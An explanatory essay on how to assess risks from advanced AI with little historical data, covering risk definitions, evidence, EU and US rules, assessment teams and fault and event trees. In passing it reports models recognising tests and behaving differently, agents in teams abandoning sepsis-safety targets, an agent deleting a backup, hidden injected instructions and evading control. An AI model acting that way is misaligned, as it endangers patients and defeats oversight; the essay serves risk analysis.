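# Assessing the risks of advanced AI when there is little historical data

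## What a risk assessment needs and what is missing for advanced AI

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Insurers do it to set premiums, and nuclear regulators do it to decide whether a reactor may run. Most assessors start from a record of past events, such as claims, crashes or failed pumps. Over the past few years, governments and AI companies have begun to assess the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The harms from these models that worry people most, such as someone starting an epidemic with a model's help, have never happened. Assessors of advanced AI therefore have little or no record to work from, which changes almost every step of the job.

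### Hazard, harm and risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a widely used definition of risk. It reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each thing that can happen is called a scenario. Its likelihood is the probability that it happens within a stated period, usually a year. Its severity is the size of the harm, meaning damage such as deaths, injuries and lost property.

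A hazard is a possible source of harm, and it can exist without hurting anyone. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in an ocean liner. People who discuss AI often blur this distinction between hazard and risk. A model that scores well on a test of laboratory virology has a dangerous capability, which is a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, what they want, what else they would need and which safeguards stand in the way. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that most published estimates of AI risk stop at measuring capabilities, and that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself.

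Risk, then, is likelihood taken together with severity. Engineers often multiply the two. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the usual formula, which multiplies probability per year by damage in euros to get a risk in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose, for illustration, that an activity has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10 people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths and adding the results gives 11.1 expected deaths a year. About 90% of that total comes from the worst scenario, which is also the one nobody has seen. If its probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the total could be about 2 or 101. Kaplan and Garrick would keep the scenarios separate and draw a curve of the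 probability of at least a given amount of damage. In this example, the annual probability is 0.0111 for 10 or more deaths, 0.0011 for 1,000 or more and 0.0001 for 100,000.

### An assessment with data

Car insurance shows how risk assessment works when there is plenty of data. Suppose an insurer covers 200,000 drivers for a year and pays 10,000 claims. The base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a known number of comparable cases, is then 0.05 claims per driver-year. If the average claim costs €3,000, each driver costs the insurer on average 0.05 × €3,000 = €150 a year, and the premium has to cover that plus expenses. Multiplying frequency by average cost works here because, across 200,000 drivers, the insurer pays close to the average.

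The insurer can check the estimate a year later. If it covers as many drivers as before, nothing else has changed and claims are independent of one another, chance will typically move the count by about 100 (the square root of 10,000) in either direction. The count will land between 9,800 and 10,200 in 19 years out of 20. A count of 11,000 would mean that driving had become more dangerous or that the first year was a poor guide, and in either case the insurer could change the price.

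All this depends on four conditions that an insurer can take for granted. First, an insurer has many similar cases to count, whereas there have been no AI-assisted epidemics. Second, it knows how many drivers it covered, but nobody knows how many people have tried to cause a disaster with an AI model, or even whether to count people, conversations or models. Third, drivers and roads change slowly, while AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may do things the last one could not. Fourth, claims arrive every week, which gives the insurer regular feedback on its estimates. With a rare catastrophe, the feedback comes too late or tells the assessor very little. For example, twenty years without one would hardly help to distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

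A car insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash, but that uncertainty is mostly chance and averages out over many drivers. The uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and could in principle be reduced by learning more. Touzet and colleagues attribute it to the missing historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the fact that developers make the models by optimisation over huge amounts of data rather than by assembling parts whose function somebody understands.

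Nuclear engineers faced a similar gap when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, because there had been too few reactor catastrophes to estimate their probability by counting. The engineers instead broke a catastrophe into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This was possible because parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough to have base rates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, argues that the method would need a good deal of adaptation before AI assessors could use it. The classical method assumes that engineers can name in advance the ways a system fails, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for their own purposes.

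### What evidence remains

Kaplan and Garrick argued that people can speak of probabilities even without data, and called the opposite view a misunderstanding. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. On this view, people need probabilities exactly when data are scarce. To give the numbers a common meaning, Kaplan and Garrick imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is as confident in the horse as someone drawing a coupon blindfolded would be that its number will be 632 or lower.

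An assessor can assign a probability to an event that has never happened, and other people will know what it means, but the probability may still be wrong. The insurer can check its estimate of 0.05 against next year's claims, but no comparable data will arrive in time to check a probability of AI catastrophe. The credibility of that probability therefore depends on the evidence behind it.

Jackson and colleagues sort that evidence into historical records, experiments and expert judgement. The records include incident databases and reports on the activities of hackers and other attackers. They are valuable because they describe real events, but companies report selectively, and an entry often shows that something happened without showing what the AI system contributed. For instance, the trackers that list software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in an attack, even where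 other sources confirm it. To estimate uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's ability to cause a given harm, an assessor also needs to know the baseline risk, which is the risk without the system. That baseline will become harder to estimate, because data on attacks without AI will become scarce as criminals and everyone else take up AI for routine work.

Assessors can run experiments before any harm occurs. The most common experiments are evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Many use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers score and compare systems. Participants at the workshop broadly agreed that evaluations are good for finding out whether a capability exists, but much less useful for estimating how likely anyone is to use it or what would happen if they did. They also worried that models may recognise a test and behave differently,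 that developers may tune models to do well on it, and that the best models now score so high on many benchmarks that testers can no longer use the scores to tell them apart.

The remaining kind of evidence is expert judgment, which assessors of nuclear safety and terrorism have long gathered by asking specialists for probabilities. This is slow and expensive, specialists have biases, and the sessions usually need an experienced facilitator. A more serious problem is that experts depend on the other kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that without earlier data to calibrate on, experts struggle to give an informed answer. If ten biologists have seen a benchmark score before giving their opinions, the score and the opinions are not eleven independent pieces of evidence. The biologists may well interpret the score better than the assessor could, but if the test was misleading, it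 probably misled all of them. How to select and combine the three kinds of evidence in a principled way remains an open problem.

### The steps of an assessment

Someone who has to carry out an assessment with such materials can work through it in this order:

1. Choose the people who will do it.
2. List the hazards and write risk scenarios, which are chains of events leading from a hazard to a harm.
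3. Search the records for comparable events and estimate how often they happen.
4. Test the AI system to produce evidence that the records lack.
5. Ask experts for the probabilities that are still missing.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk, with its uncertainty.
7. Have the assessment checked by people who did not write it.
8. Decide whether to release the system, restrict it, add safeguards or stop, usually with the help of a risk threshold, a level of risk that the developer or a regulator has set beforehand.

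In practice, assessors often return to earlier steps. A test may reveal an ability that nobody had listed, and they then have to revise the list and the scenarios. When a new version of the model comes out, they may have to reconsider nearly the whole assessment.

### Who has to do one anyway

Although the method for assessing these risks is still immature, the European Union already requires assessments from providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the market. Regulators presume that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of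 up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their particular duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). However, the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028.

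Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the warning that following it is not conclusive proof. Signatories to the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, promise a full assessment before they place a model on the market. They must identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and assess again. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

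For each risk, signatories must model how it could come about and estimate its probability and severity, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but names no method for modelling a risk. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among researchers on which methods qualify. Leaving the methods open can be defended, since a method that the drafters had named in 2025 might already be out of date. But because an estimate can be a probability distribution or just the word "moderate", two companies can both follow the chapter and produce assessments of the same risk that nobody can compare.

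California's legislators were more exact about what developers must assess. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

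- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than such a model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first exclusion is a rough baseline, since information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count against the developer. The definition gives figures for severity in deaths, injuries and dollars, but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Because the harm must occur in a single incident,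 ten thousand small frauds would not count as a catastrophe under this law, whatever their total cost.

The main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and publish summaries of their assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of these models, every three months by default. They can choose how to make the assessments. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the Office will publish yearly anonymised summaries of these reports, which may gradually provide some of the record that assessors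 lack today.

New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires large developers to set up and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime or AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

At the federal level the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control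 Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors normally compare a company's work with an accepted standard, but these companies are due to hire auditors before the control standards are due.

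## Choosing the people who do the assessment

The first step is to choose who will do the assessment. A record of past events makes up for some of what assessors do not know. For example, a car insurer whose staff have never heard of a dangerous junction will still see the claims from it. Advanced AI has no such record, so a harm that nobody on the team thinks of will probably be missing from the assessment.

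The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) describes a case in which scientists lacked knowledge that other people had. Radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident had contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. British scientists assumed that the soil would soon lock the caesium away, as the clay soils of southern England do. But Cumbria's acidic soils, rich in organic matter, left the caesium available to the grass, so the sheep kept taking it in as they grazed. Officials had assured farmers that the problem would last a few weeks, but it lasted much longer. They also advised farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, which was impossible on unfenced land.

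### The knowledge that each step needs

| Step | What the team needs to know | Who usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| List hazards and write scenarios | What the system can do, how people in the field attack, defend and make mistakes, and who could get hurt | AI researchers, domain specialists, affected people |
| Search the records | Which past events are comparable, and how to estimate from a handful of them | Domain specialists, statisticians |
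| Test the system | How to bring out its full ability, and which tasks matter for the harm | AI researchers, domain specialists |
| Ask experts for probabilities | How to put the questions and combine the answers | Facilitators, statisticians |
| Combine the estimates | How the steps of a scenario depend on each other | Risk analysts, statisticians |
| Check the assessment | All of the above, without a stake in the result | Outside reviewers |
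| Decide | Whose harm counts, what the law requires and who may accept the risk | Ethicists, lawyers, affected people, responsible managers or officials |

AI researchers can explain what a system did in a test and how the test might mislead. They usually know much less about the safeguards that could keep that ability from causing harm, such as a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's routine for spotting an unusual infection. The team therefore also needs people who work in finance, medicine, cyber defence or biosecurity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting that Oxford researchers convened, adds that estimating misuse requires knowledge of attackers' abilities as well as the system's. It suggests that AI developers get some of this information from bodies such as government AI safety institutes, which are better placed to collect it.

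Risk analysts turn these contributions into one model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how an analyst traces paths from a feature of the system to a harm in society, places the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands (for example, powers of ten), and writes down the evidence and assumptions behind those estimates.

The EU's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), already requires some of this mixture. Teams that evaluate a model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. The chapter suggests that evaluators have a PhD or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a directly relevant field. These requirements cover the people who test the model, so a company could meet them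 and still leave a much narrower group to choose the scenarios or decide what counts as harm.

### What each missing discipline would cost

Suppose a company has built an AI system that plans laboratory biology experiments, reads the results and suggests why an experiment failed. The company wants to know how much the system would raise the chance that someone deliberately causes an outbreak. In the assessment team's scenario, a person must plan the work, carry it out in a laboratory and escape notice. For illustration, suppose the chances of success at these stages without AI are 10%, 5% and 20%, each assuming success at the stage before. An attempt would then succeed with probability 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the system raises the first chance to 50% and doesn't change the others, the probability rises to 0.005, or 1 in 200.

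Without a biosecurity specialist, the team might assess only planning, the stage that is easiest to test on a computer, and report a 50% chance of success when the overall chance is 0.5%. The specialist could also notice when an estimate is too low. If advice on failed experiments raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 5% to 15%, the overall chance triples to 1.5%.

The 50% figure comes from a test, and a team without an AI researcher could easily get it wrong. The team might test only the version the company plans to sell, which refuses half the questions, and conclude that the system is weak. An AI researcher would ask for the version with the fewest safeguards, try different instructions and tools, and check whether the test questions had been in the training data. Refusals also matter, but a determined user may find a way around them, so the team should estimate their effect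 separately.

Suppose the team runs a trial on a harmless laboratory task, and three of 20 novices with the system succeed, against one of 20 without it. A statistician would caution against concluding that the system triples success, because if it made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four successes in the group that had it about 30% of the time. The trial is also far too small to show that the system is harmless.

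A risk analyst makes sure that the specialists' findings fit together. For example, the AI researcher may lower the planning estimate to allow for the system's refusals. A security engineer, working from a separate report, may then multiply the total by 0.1 because the refusals stop nine users in ten. Each adjustment is reasonable on its own, but together they count the same safeguard twice and make the final figure much too low.

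A lawyer might notice that the team has counted the wrong thing. For example, a team that counts only deaths would put a scenario with 40 deaths and 200 serious injuries below California's threshold of 50 people, but the law counts deaths and serious injuries together. An ethicist would ask about people the team's model leaves out, such as patients who would benefit from the research the system speeds up, and people in countries with few hospitals, where the same outbreak would kill more.

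People close to the hazard can also correct factual errors. When the team put the chance of escaping notice at 20%, it may have assumed that laboratories follow their own rules on supervision, and technicians would know whether they do. The National Academies committee found this kind of error in estimates of farm workers' exposure to pesticides. Analysts seriously underestimated the exposure because they assumed that workers wore the prescribed protective gear, when large numbers of migrant workers did not regularly wear it.

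### Why values enter the estimate

Estimating a risk already involves choices about what matters, though many people would leave the estimate to scientists and bring in ethics only when somebody has to decide what to do about the risk. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer if one counts accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly more dangerous if one counts deaths per thousand miners. More data could not show which measure is correct, because the first suits a government that needs a given amount of coal and the second suits a union leader.

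AI assessors face the same choice. If a new model halves the harm per conversation but people use it ten times as much, annual harm rises fivefold, even though the developer could truthfully report less harm per conversation.

The committee also describes a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, over how much an assessment should cover. The city, whose residents were mostly low-income African Americans, already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and other hazardous sites when someone proposed a soil decontamination plant. The state planned to estimate the health risk that the plant would add. Community representatives objected that this left out the hazards they already faced, and the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole. AI developers usually assess their own models one at a time, but Caputo and colleagues note that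 society accepts the risk from all of them together.

Another argument for bringing values into the estimate is that someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Inductive Risk and Values* (Douglas, 2000) defines inductive risk as the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

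In the trial with 20 novices in each group, for example, people may die if the team wrongly treats the system as harmless. If the team wrongly treats it as dangerous, the company loses sales and biologists lose a useful tool. Suppose the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second, and let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous. The expected harm is then 99*p* from treating the system as harmless and 1 − *p* from treating it as dangerous, so caution is the better policy once *p* exceeds 1 in 100. If the two mistakes were equally bad, *p* would have to exceed 1 in 2.

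Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. On this view the team should report that the system has, say, a 30% chance of being dangerous, and let the company or the regulator decide whether that is too high. One attraction is that people for whom a mistake would have different consequences can all use the same number. Another is that the number contains no hidden margin for caution. If five specialists each triple their estimate to be on the safe side and the estimates are then multiplied together, the result is 243 times too high, and the decision-maker cannot tell how much of it is based on evidence.

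Rudner had anticipated this reply. He would say that a scientist who settles on 30% is also accepting a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports 30%. Douglas added that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In the dioxin research that Douglas examined, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and their decisions on borderline slides affected how dangerous the chemical seemed. Dressel describes science, on this view, as a sequence of decisions under risk.

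The dispute is still open. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey. Henschen also defends Isaac Levi's objection that deciding how to act requires value judgements of this kind but deciding what to believe does not. In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell offers a new defence of Jeffrey's position and argues that letting values into scientific judgements conflicts with principles of scientific ethics.

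Jeffrey's advice is good for the final report, because a decision-maker can do more with a probability and its uncertainty than with a verdict of "safe". But the team must still choose which scenarios to model, how to score a borderline answer in a test and when to stop testing. It can write those choices down and show how the estimate changes under the alternatives. If its members cannot agree whether the biology system helps with laboratory work, they can report both estimates, 0.005 and 0.015, and explain the difference.

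### Making the disciplines work together

A company could hire all these people, have each write a chapter and still double-count the safeguard. *Understanding Risk* recommends an "analytic-deliberative process". The National Academies define analysis as the use of rigorous, replicable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation covers how people raise issues, exchange views, weigh evidence and try to persuade each other. The committee wanted both at every step, because deliberation helps decide what to analyse and the results then inform further discussion.

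In the biology example, the whole group would first agree on which harms to consider and how to measure them. The specialists would then run the tests and do the calculations. When they presented their estimate of 0.005, the others would question the assumptions, and the specialists might revise the third stage in response to the technicians' doubts about supervision. The committee criticised agencies that ask for comments only after most of the work is done, a practice known as "decide, announce, defend".

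Stern (1998), in *Understanding Understanding Risk and Moving Forward*, acknowledges that this approach seems paradoxical, because a scientific understanding of the choices requires people who are not scientists. The committee did not think that everyone should take part in everything. Routine decisions may need very little discussion, and organisers have to avoid both ending the discussion too early and letting it delay the decision needlessly. People who benefit from delay may demand more analysis simply to cause it.

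The committee also admitted that little was known systematically about which forms of deliberation work. Agencies had rarely reported the results of their efforts, and the National Academies' own examples mostly lacked careful evaluation or even a clear definition of success. Advanced AI adds two difficulties. It is much harder to decide whom to invite, because an epidemic could affect almost anyone, whereas Chester had about 40,000 residents. And detailed scenarios of a biological attack should not be shared at a public meeting. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. Members of the public could then discuss whose harm counts and what level of risk is tolerable without seeing how an attack would work.

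### Whether mixed teams do better

Some of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff often go through a treatment step by step and score what could go wrong. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* compared physicists' scores with those of the therapists who treat the patients, and found that the two professions differed significantly on 12% of the possible failures. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, on a whole-body radiation treatment, found that ratings varied between professions, in a different pattern at each of two institutions. A team drawn from one profession would have missed these disagreements. However, a difference in scores does not show who was right, and *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier research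 had found some of these methods to be unreliable.

A mixed group can also help because someone in it may know the answer. *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* gives the example of a question on the smallpox virus, which a virologist could answer at once and most other scientists could not. If 1 scientist in 20 knows the answer, a random group of five has a 23% chance of including one who does, and a group of 40 has an 87% chance. But making a group larger may achieve little if its members only pool their estimates. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the combined judgements of 58 people were no more accurate than those of the average group of five to nine. Finding out which knowledge is missing and inviting one person who has it takes less effort than assembling a large group.

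The group must then recognise who knows what, and reputation is a poor guide. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor predictor of performance. People without the usual credentials sometimes do well. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* found that English primary-school teachers, asked for judgements about COVID-19 in their schools, collectively performed as well as many groups of professional experts, although they tended to give less precise answers than a comparable medical panel.

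Discussion changes experts' estimates but doesn't always make them more confident. In a New Zealand study of risks to coastal ecosystems, *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, experts agreed more after a workshop but gave wider ranges. The wider ranges may be an improvement, since experts are prone to overconfidence. Agreement can also come from groupthink, in which people stop questioning each other.

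Including the public may change how likely the risks are judged to be more than it changes their order. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with AI experts on 18 scenarios. The voters thought the harms were significantly more likely, but the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Assessors' backgrounds can also affect how severe they judge a harm to be. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites an experiment in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation with a model as more harmful than outsiders did.

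These studies support using a mixed team to list hazards more strongly than they support expecting its probability estimates to be more accurate. Checking an extra hazard takes a little time, but if the team leaves one off the list, it may never come up again. None of the studies tested whether mixed teams estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe more accurately.

### The shortage of people who know both fields

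Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought useful estimates require experts who know a risk domain deeply and also understand enough about AI development. Domain experts are scarce, and people with both kinds of knowledge are even scarcer. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more professionals learn how AI systems work in practice.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people about red teaming, which is trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none reported working with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research showing that most company employees who do this work have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics.

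If a team cannot find someone with both kinds of knowledge, it can pair two people, but the pair need time together before they give any numbers. A biosecurity specialist who last tried an AI system a year ago will have an outdated idea of what AI can do, and a few days of using a current system on harmless tasks would help. Meanwhile, the AI researcher could watch laboratory work and see how often it fails for reasons missing from the written instructions. The EU's safety chapter treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, which leaves some room for this.

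### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. They have access to its internal test results, its training data and the versions without safeguards. But a finding of high risk could delay a release that their employer is counting on. Jackson and colleagues point to strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to play down the risks of their systems. Even an honest team will produce a biased assessment if it looks hard for errors in alarming results but accepts reassuring ones with little checking.

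Leaving the developer out of the assessment would lose most of the information. Some workshop participants therefore wanted developers to produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would check, challenge or extend with their own information. Participants also warned against letting the same organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it. Assigning evaluators at random from a qualified pool could weaken the tie between evaluator and developer, because the developer could not pick a lenient one.

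Outsiders have biases too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more about AI than other experts do. A team made up only of such specialists could overestimate the risk in good faith, just as a developer could underestimate it. Members should declare their employers, funders and published positions at the start, and be able to record a dissenting estimate in the final report.

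Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, developers must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own. Independent evaluators do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for their management, and the developer does not control their conclusions. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without their express permission. It can skip the external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already qualified as a safe reference, or if it finds no qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few people know both biology and AI, developers may end up using this exception for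 biological risks, where the possible harm is among the largest.

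## Listing the ways a complex AI system could cause harm

Once the team is in place, it lists the hazards and writes the risk scenarios. Leaving a scenario off the list has the same effect on the total risk estimate as giving it a probability of zero.

### Why the list is harder to complete than for a reactor

Engineers who assess a reactor, an aircraft or an electricity grid can start from a drawing of its parts. For a grid, as Wisakanto and colleagues describe, the drawing shows the generators, lines, transformers and breakers and how they connect. The engineers may still miss an accident caused by parts interacting unexpectedly. But the drawing shows them where to look, and if it has 40 breakers and the analysis covers only 39, someone can notice that one is missing.

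Nobody can make a drawing of an AI model that shows what each part does, because developers train the model instead of assembling it from parts they understand. Researchers have tried to work out what the parts of a trained model do, but Wisakanto and colleagues think these models are still hard to analyze part by part. A model's abilities can also combine. For example, a model that can find personal details online and write persuasive letters could help someone commit a kind of fraud that testing either ability alone would not reveal.

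The uses of a general-purpose model are also open-ended, and each use can go wrong in its own ways. An aircraft manufacturer knows its product will carry people and cargo between airports, within limits of weight and weather. An AI developer sells the same model to schools, banks and hospitals, and customers keep finding new uses after release.

The harm also depends on the people and the setting. A wrong answer about a drug dose does little harm if a pharmacist checks it, but may kill a patient who is alone at home. Wisakanto and colleagues sort hazards by where they arise: inside the system, between AI systems, between a system and its immediate surroundings, or in society as its effects spread. The further the effects spread from the system, the harder it is to test for them meaningfully or spot early warning signs.

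### Why a group of agents needs its own entries

Companies increasingly run teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Assessors would save a lot of work if they could study one agent and assume that a team of copies behaves the same way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on five of Anthropic's Claude models.

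In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the program treated nobody else, the total would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured how much safety the agents gave up.

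A team of one manager and eight programmers usually gave up more than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's behaviour, the model's general ability or the same team's result on the other task.

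Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

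The study covered only Claude models, on tasks chosen to have conflicting goals, so the gaps it found may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But it shows that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a team. A list of harms for a system with several agents therefore needs entries that a list for a single agent would not include, such as "every agent finishes its part and none checks the whole".

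### Four ways to analyse the same accident

Safety engineers have several methods for working out how an accident could happen. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to update the server that holds patients' medication records. The agent tests each update on a copy of the server, an engineer approves it, and the agent installs it at night. If the main server stops, a backup takes over. The numbers below are invented.

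With a fault tree, analysts start from the harm and work backwards. They write "nurses cannot see the records" at the top and list what would have to happen first. Both servers would have to be down. A faulty update or something else, such as a power cut, could stop the main server. A faulty update gets through only if the agent produces one (2% of updates), the test misses it (10%) and the engineer misses it (20%).

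Analysts multiply the probabilities when several events must all happen, as in 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004. They add them when any one of several causes is enough, which is a good approximation if the probabilities are small. If other causes stop the server on 0.0006 of update nights, it stops on 0.001 of update nights in total. With a 5% chance that the backup fails as well, nurses lose the records on 0.00005 of update nights, or 1 in 20,000.

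For a pump, analysts could extend the tree down to the seal and the motor, which have their own failure rates. But they can't break "the agent produces a faulty update" into smaller parts, so the 2% has to come from tests or guesswork. The agent may also cause the harm in a way that isn't on the tree, such as by deleting the backup to make room for a large update.

With an event tree, analysts start from a first failure and work forwards. Here a faulty update is already running on the main server:

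| What the main server does | What happens next | Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops (90%) | Backup takes over (95%) | Short interruption | 85.5% |
| Stops (90%) | Backup fails (5%) | Nurses cannot see the records | 4.5% |
| Keeps running but shows some wrong doses (10%) | Pharmacist notices (80%) | Delay while staff correct the doses | 8% |
| Keeps running but shows some wrong doses (10%) | Pharmacist does not notice (20%) | Patients may get the wrong dose | 2% |

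The last row is the most dangerous, and the fault tree could not have included it because that tree started from nurses being unable to see the records, whereas here they see records that are wrong. But to build an event tree, analysts must know the first failure and what can follow it. Physics limits what can follow a failure in a reactor, while an AI agent can react to each obstacle by trying something else, so analysts have no natural point at which to stop adding branches.

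A bow-tie diagram combines the two. Analysts put "a faulty update is running" in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The causes might be that the agent misread its instructions, that an attacker hid a false instruction in the update's documentation, or that the copy of the server was out of date. Analysts mark the safeguards on the connecting lines: the test and the engineer on the left, the backup and the pharmacist on the right. A manager can then see that the pharmacist is the only safeguard that could keep a wrong record from affecting a patient.

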